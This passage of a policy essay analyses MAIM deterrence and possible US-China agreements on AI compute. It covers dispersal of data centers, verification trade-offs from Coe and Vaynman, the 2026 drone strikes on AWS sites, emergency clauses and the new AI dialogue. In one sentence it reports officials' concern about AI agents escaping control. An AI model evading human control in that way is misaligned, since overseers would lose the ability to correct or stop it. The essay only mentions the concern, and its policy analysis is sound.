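A reader who defended MAIM in a comment on their essay accepted part of the objection about visibility. The reader suggested that states which value mutual vulnerability might agree to centralize their compute even after technology made this unnecessary. The reader also predicted that a state trying to escape MAIM would disperse and harden its compute as much as possible, and that rivals might come to see this as an act of war. This comment is the closest the debate over MAIM comes to proposing a limit on dispersal.

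Another problem, raised by the political scientist Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the research organization RAND, is that a state that halts its AI program bears "essentially the same costs" as one whose program a rival destroys (quoted in Hendrycks and Khoja 2025, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*). A state may therefore have little to lose by racing.

Dispersing compute could make sabotage a weaker deterrent. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 points, halting is worth nothing, and rivals stop 90 percent of attempts. If a racer whose attempt fails loses only the program, racing is worth 10 points on average. To deter the attempt, rivals would have to impose an extra loss of more than about 11 points for each failure (10 ÷ 0.9). If dispersal lets half of all attempts succeed, the extra loss would have to exceed 100 points (50 ÷ 0.5), about nine times as much.

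Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. They argue that hardening a project takes money and time away from research, and that a state that hardens its projects and refuses to negotiate reveals its intentions, which would justify stronger measures against it. They also argue that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence, doesn't require retaliation or certainty about who attacked, because rivals would strike the project before it succeeded.

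Arnold objects that a rival's AI progress is hard to observe. He doubts that chips and data centers are good measures of it, since in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed relatively little computing power. He also thinks a breakthrough could come faster than spies could report it. Each side would know this, so each might attack early in case the other was about to attack. Spying could make things worse, because the access a state uses to monitor a rival's AI project would also let it steal the technology.

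Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They expect an intelligence recursion to take months or years, long enough for rivals to respond. They are right that governments would worry about one another's AI even without a theory of deterrence. But Arnold's point is still an objection to an agreement that uses the number and location of chips as a warning of danger.

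The claim that hardening reveals a state's intentions is also weak when applied to dispersal. Companies spread their compute to find electricity, survive equipment failures and be near customers. A Chinese analyst who saw an American company split its training across ten sites couldn't infer from this alone that Washington was trying to dominate the world. An agreed limit would make dispersal better evidence of intent, because a state that exceeded the limit would have broken an explicit promise.

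### What a list of sites gives away

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why rival governments often reject agreements that would save both sides money. Monitoring must reveal enough that cheating would probably be detected, but not so much that the monitoring state gains a large military advantage. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. Without inspections, and ignoring the discount on future gains, a deal can hold only if

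[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race. G is how much better off the cheater is if it arms than if it is caught and punished, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward that a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

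Suppose λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 0.5, so the temptation to cheat is 3.5. If satellites and spies notice 20 percent of attempts, the cheater expects to lose only 2.8, so the deal fails. The deal works if they notice at least 28 percent. Inspections could easily raise the detection rate that far, but they may also make the inspected state easier to attack, possibly enough that the watching state would rather attack than keep the deal.

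Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods whose arms races made up almost 40 percent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.

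Large data centers resemble those warships because outsiders already know where the biggest ones are. A list of sites above 100 megawatts would probably satisfy both requirements.

A list of smaller compute sites would help an attacker more than a list of missile bases. Missile launchers could be away from their listed bases when an attack came, but the list of compute sites would stay accurate enough for targeting until the owner moved or replaced the chips.

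Details about each site could be more dangerous to disclose than its coordinates. Suppose a campus has ten halls and only one trains frontier models. An attacker who doesn't know which one must hit all ten, much as the Soviets would have had to attack 23 shelters to be sure of destroying one MX missile. A register that listed the chips and network connections in each hall would reduce the ten targets to one. Inspectors on site could also learn where the power and cooling equipment was.

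Governments could reduce the risk by encrypting the list. Each state would encrypt the entry for each small site separately, hand over all the encrypted entries at the start, and open only the ones its rival picked. The state couldn't change an entry after seeing which ones the rival had chosen. If a state had 200 small sites and opened ten entries a year, the rival would learn the locations of 5 percent of the sites each year. If 20 of the entries were false, there would be about a two in three chance of the rival finding at least one of them in the first year.

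Sealed lists would suit an agreement meant to count chips, but they would defeat the purpose of MAIM, which requires each side to know what to attack. A MAIM agreement fails Coe and Vaynman's security requirement by design. A government might still accept one if it feared a rival's superintelligence more than an attack on its own data centers. Few governments have publicly expressed a fear that strong.

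### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The Iranian drone strikes of March 1, 2026, give some idea of how owners react when data centers become targets. Drones directly hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, meaning one of the very largest, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

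Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones with separate buildings and power supplies. The design allows for the loss of one zone, but Iranian strikes disabled two of the three in the Emirates. Several banks and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruptions. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that a region's zones are all within 100 km of one another. That distance protects a region from a fire or flood but not from attack by a country with long-range drones.

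Two days after the strikes, Amazon reported progress on repairs in the Emirates. More than six months later, the sites in both countries were still offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Some customers lost their data permanently, according to Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Amazon had told customers to move their work to other regions and gave no date for restoring service.

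The long outage supports MAIM's assumption that a few cheap weapons can disable a data center for months. It also shows why an owner would resist promising to keep compute concentrated. The Emirates has reportedly considered putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. By Hendrycks and Khoja's reasoning, a rival might see this as preparation for a bid for dominance, though the obvious explanation is that drones had just hit two data centers in the country.

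### An emergency clause for compute

An AI agreement would need some version of START I's clause on dispersal in a crisis. Otherwise, a government that expected an attack would have to break the agreement to save its chips. But moving a 100,000-chip cluster takes about a month, and drones reached Amazon's buildings within a week of American and Israeli strikes on Iran, so an evacuation would help only in a long war or a crisis that built up gradually.

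Data can move much faster. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 terabits, so an owner could copy it over a 400-gigabit-per-second link in 40 seconds. An agreement that limited only the location of chips would leave owners free to copy their models to other sites. An attack would then destroy their computing capacity, but they could still run the models elsewhere.

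Copying START I's clause on emergency dispersal would leave little limit on training. Suppose a state moved 100,000 H100s to prepared sites, suspended inspections, and announced two months later that the emergency was over. At the pace the MIRI draft treaty assumes, those chips could have performed about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. Inspectors could check that every chip had come back, but they couldn't undo the training. Missiles that returned to their bases, by contrast, posed the same danger as before they left.

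A narrower clause could require owners to keep evacuated chips switched off. Owners would report the chips' serial numbers, seal the chips in storage, and let inspectors check the seals and serial numbers afterward. Dispersed missiles deter only if they are ready to fire, whereas chips can sit unused in storage and still work after the crisis ends. The clause would protect owners' investment without permitting a secret training run, provided inspectors could trust the seals.

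Governments would probably want some of the chips to keep working, since military planning increasingly uses AI, and hospitals and banks need computing in wartime. Suppose the clause allowed 2 percent of a million chips to operate at undisclosed sites. Those 20,000 chips would need almost ten months to match the computation used to train Grok 4, which might be an acceptable risk if the agreement aimed to stop frontier training. But they would exceed the much lower limit in the MIRI draft in about 14 hours. A time limit would also help. START I set none, but the amount of training chips can do depends on how long they run, so an AI clause might expire after 30 days unless the other side agreed to extend it.

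Even a narrow clause allowing owners to move chips conflicts with MAIM, because owners would use it when they expected sabotage, which is when MAIM depends on the chips staying put. Without the clause, an owner expecting sabotage would have to either obey the agreement and lose the chips or move them and appear to confirm the rival's suspicions. An agreement meant only to count chips could include such a clause fairly easily.

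### Who would give up more

The Soviets would have given up more than the Americans under a ban on mobile missiles, because only they had already deployed some. For compute the positions are nearly reversed, since most of the largest AI sites are American. Under a limit, the United States would lose an advantage it already has, while China would give up the chance to catch up.

Neither government seems eager to make that trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. He thought China was probably many years behind in making chips, according to Reuters. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country with a comfortable lead and a rival that expects to catch up both have reasons to wait.

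A register would also reveal more about China than about the United States, because Chinese sites are harder for outsiders to study. It might show that China had fewer working chips than its rivals feared, much as Britain worried that inspections would expose its weaknesses. Listing smuggled chips would also be embarrassing, unless the agreement promised not to punish their owners.

This difference may make a bargain possible. Arnold thinks Chinese spies can observe American labs more easily than American spies can observe Chinese ones, so inspections would be worth more to Washington. Limits on new capacity would be worth more to Beijing. The United States could accept slower growth in return for access to Chinese sites. START I contained similar trades. Because the treaty as a whole also limited American forces, the Soviets accepted rules on mobile missiles that in practice applied only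 to them.

Private ownership makes such a bargain harder to carry out. The Soviet government owned its missile trucks and could order them into the forest or back to base. Most of the American chips that a treaty would cover belong to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and xAI, which answer to customers and shareholders. The US government would need laws to let foreign inspectors in and to control where companies put their chips, and it might have to compensate the companies. START I did allow foreign monitors at an American contractor's missile plant, but the government was the main buyer of that plant's missiles.

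Missiles had no civilian customers, but limits on compute would affect banks and hospitals as well as AI laboratories, so more people would have a reason to lobby against them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general problem that governments want to limit the military use of a technology without losing its valuable civilian uses.

Domestic politics could also make an agreement more likely. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead rivals to try arms control, but that governments that expect deception will try it only with intensive verification. START I fits this pattern reasonably well, because the Soviets accepted American inspectors after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. By this argument, a change of leadership in Washington or Beijing might do more for an AI agreement than another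 summit between the present leaders.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Guo also said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported.

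So far the topics have mostly been dangers to both countries. Bessent has mentioned AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. In November he said officials expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government has publicly proposed discussing how many chips it has or where they are.

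The incident channel would need some of the same machinery as a chip agreement. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which incidents to pass on. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also quotes McGuire's view that the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. The superpowers set up their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, four years before they signed START I, and later used them to send the treaty's notices. An AI channel could do a similar job for a chip agreement, but only after years of reliable use.

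The White House had said the dialogue would meet by November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, and Xi called for closer coordination on the safety risks of AI, but news reports through late that month describe no formal session of the dialogue. Three days before the presidents met, Washington had restricted Chinese companies' remote use of American chips, and Beijing objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). George Chen, a consultant at the Asia Group, told a reporter in Shenzhen that the two sides could more easily make progress on farm trade than on AI. The presidents expected to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
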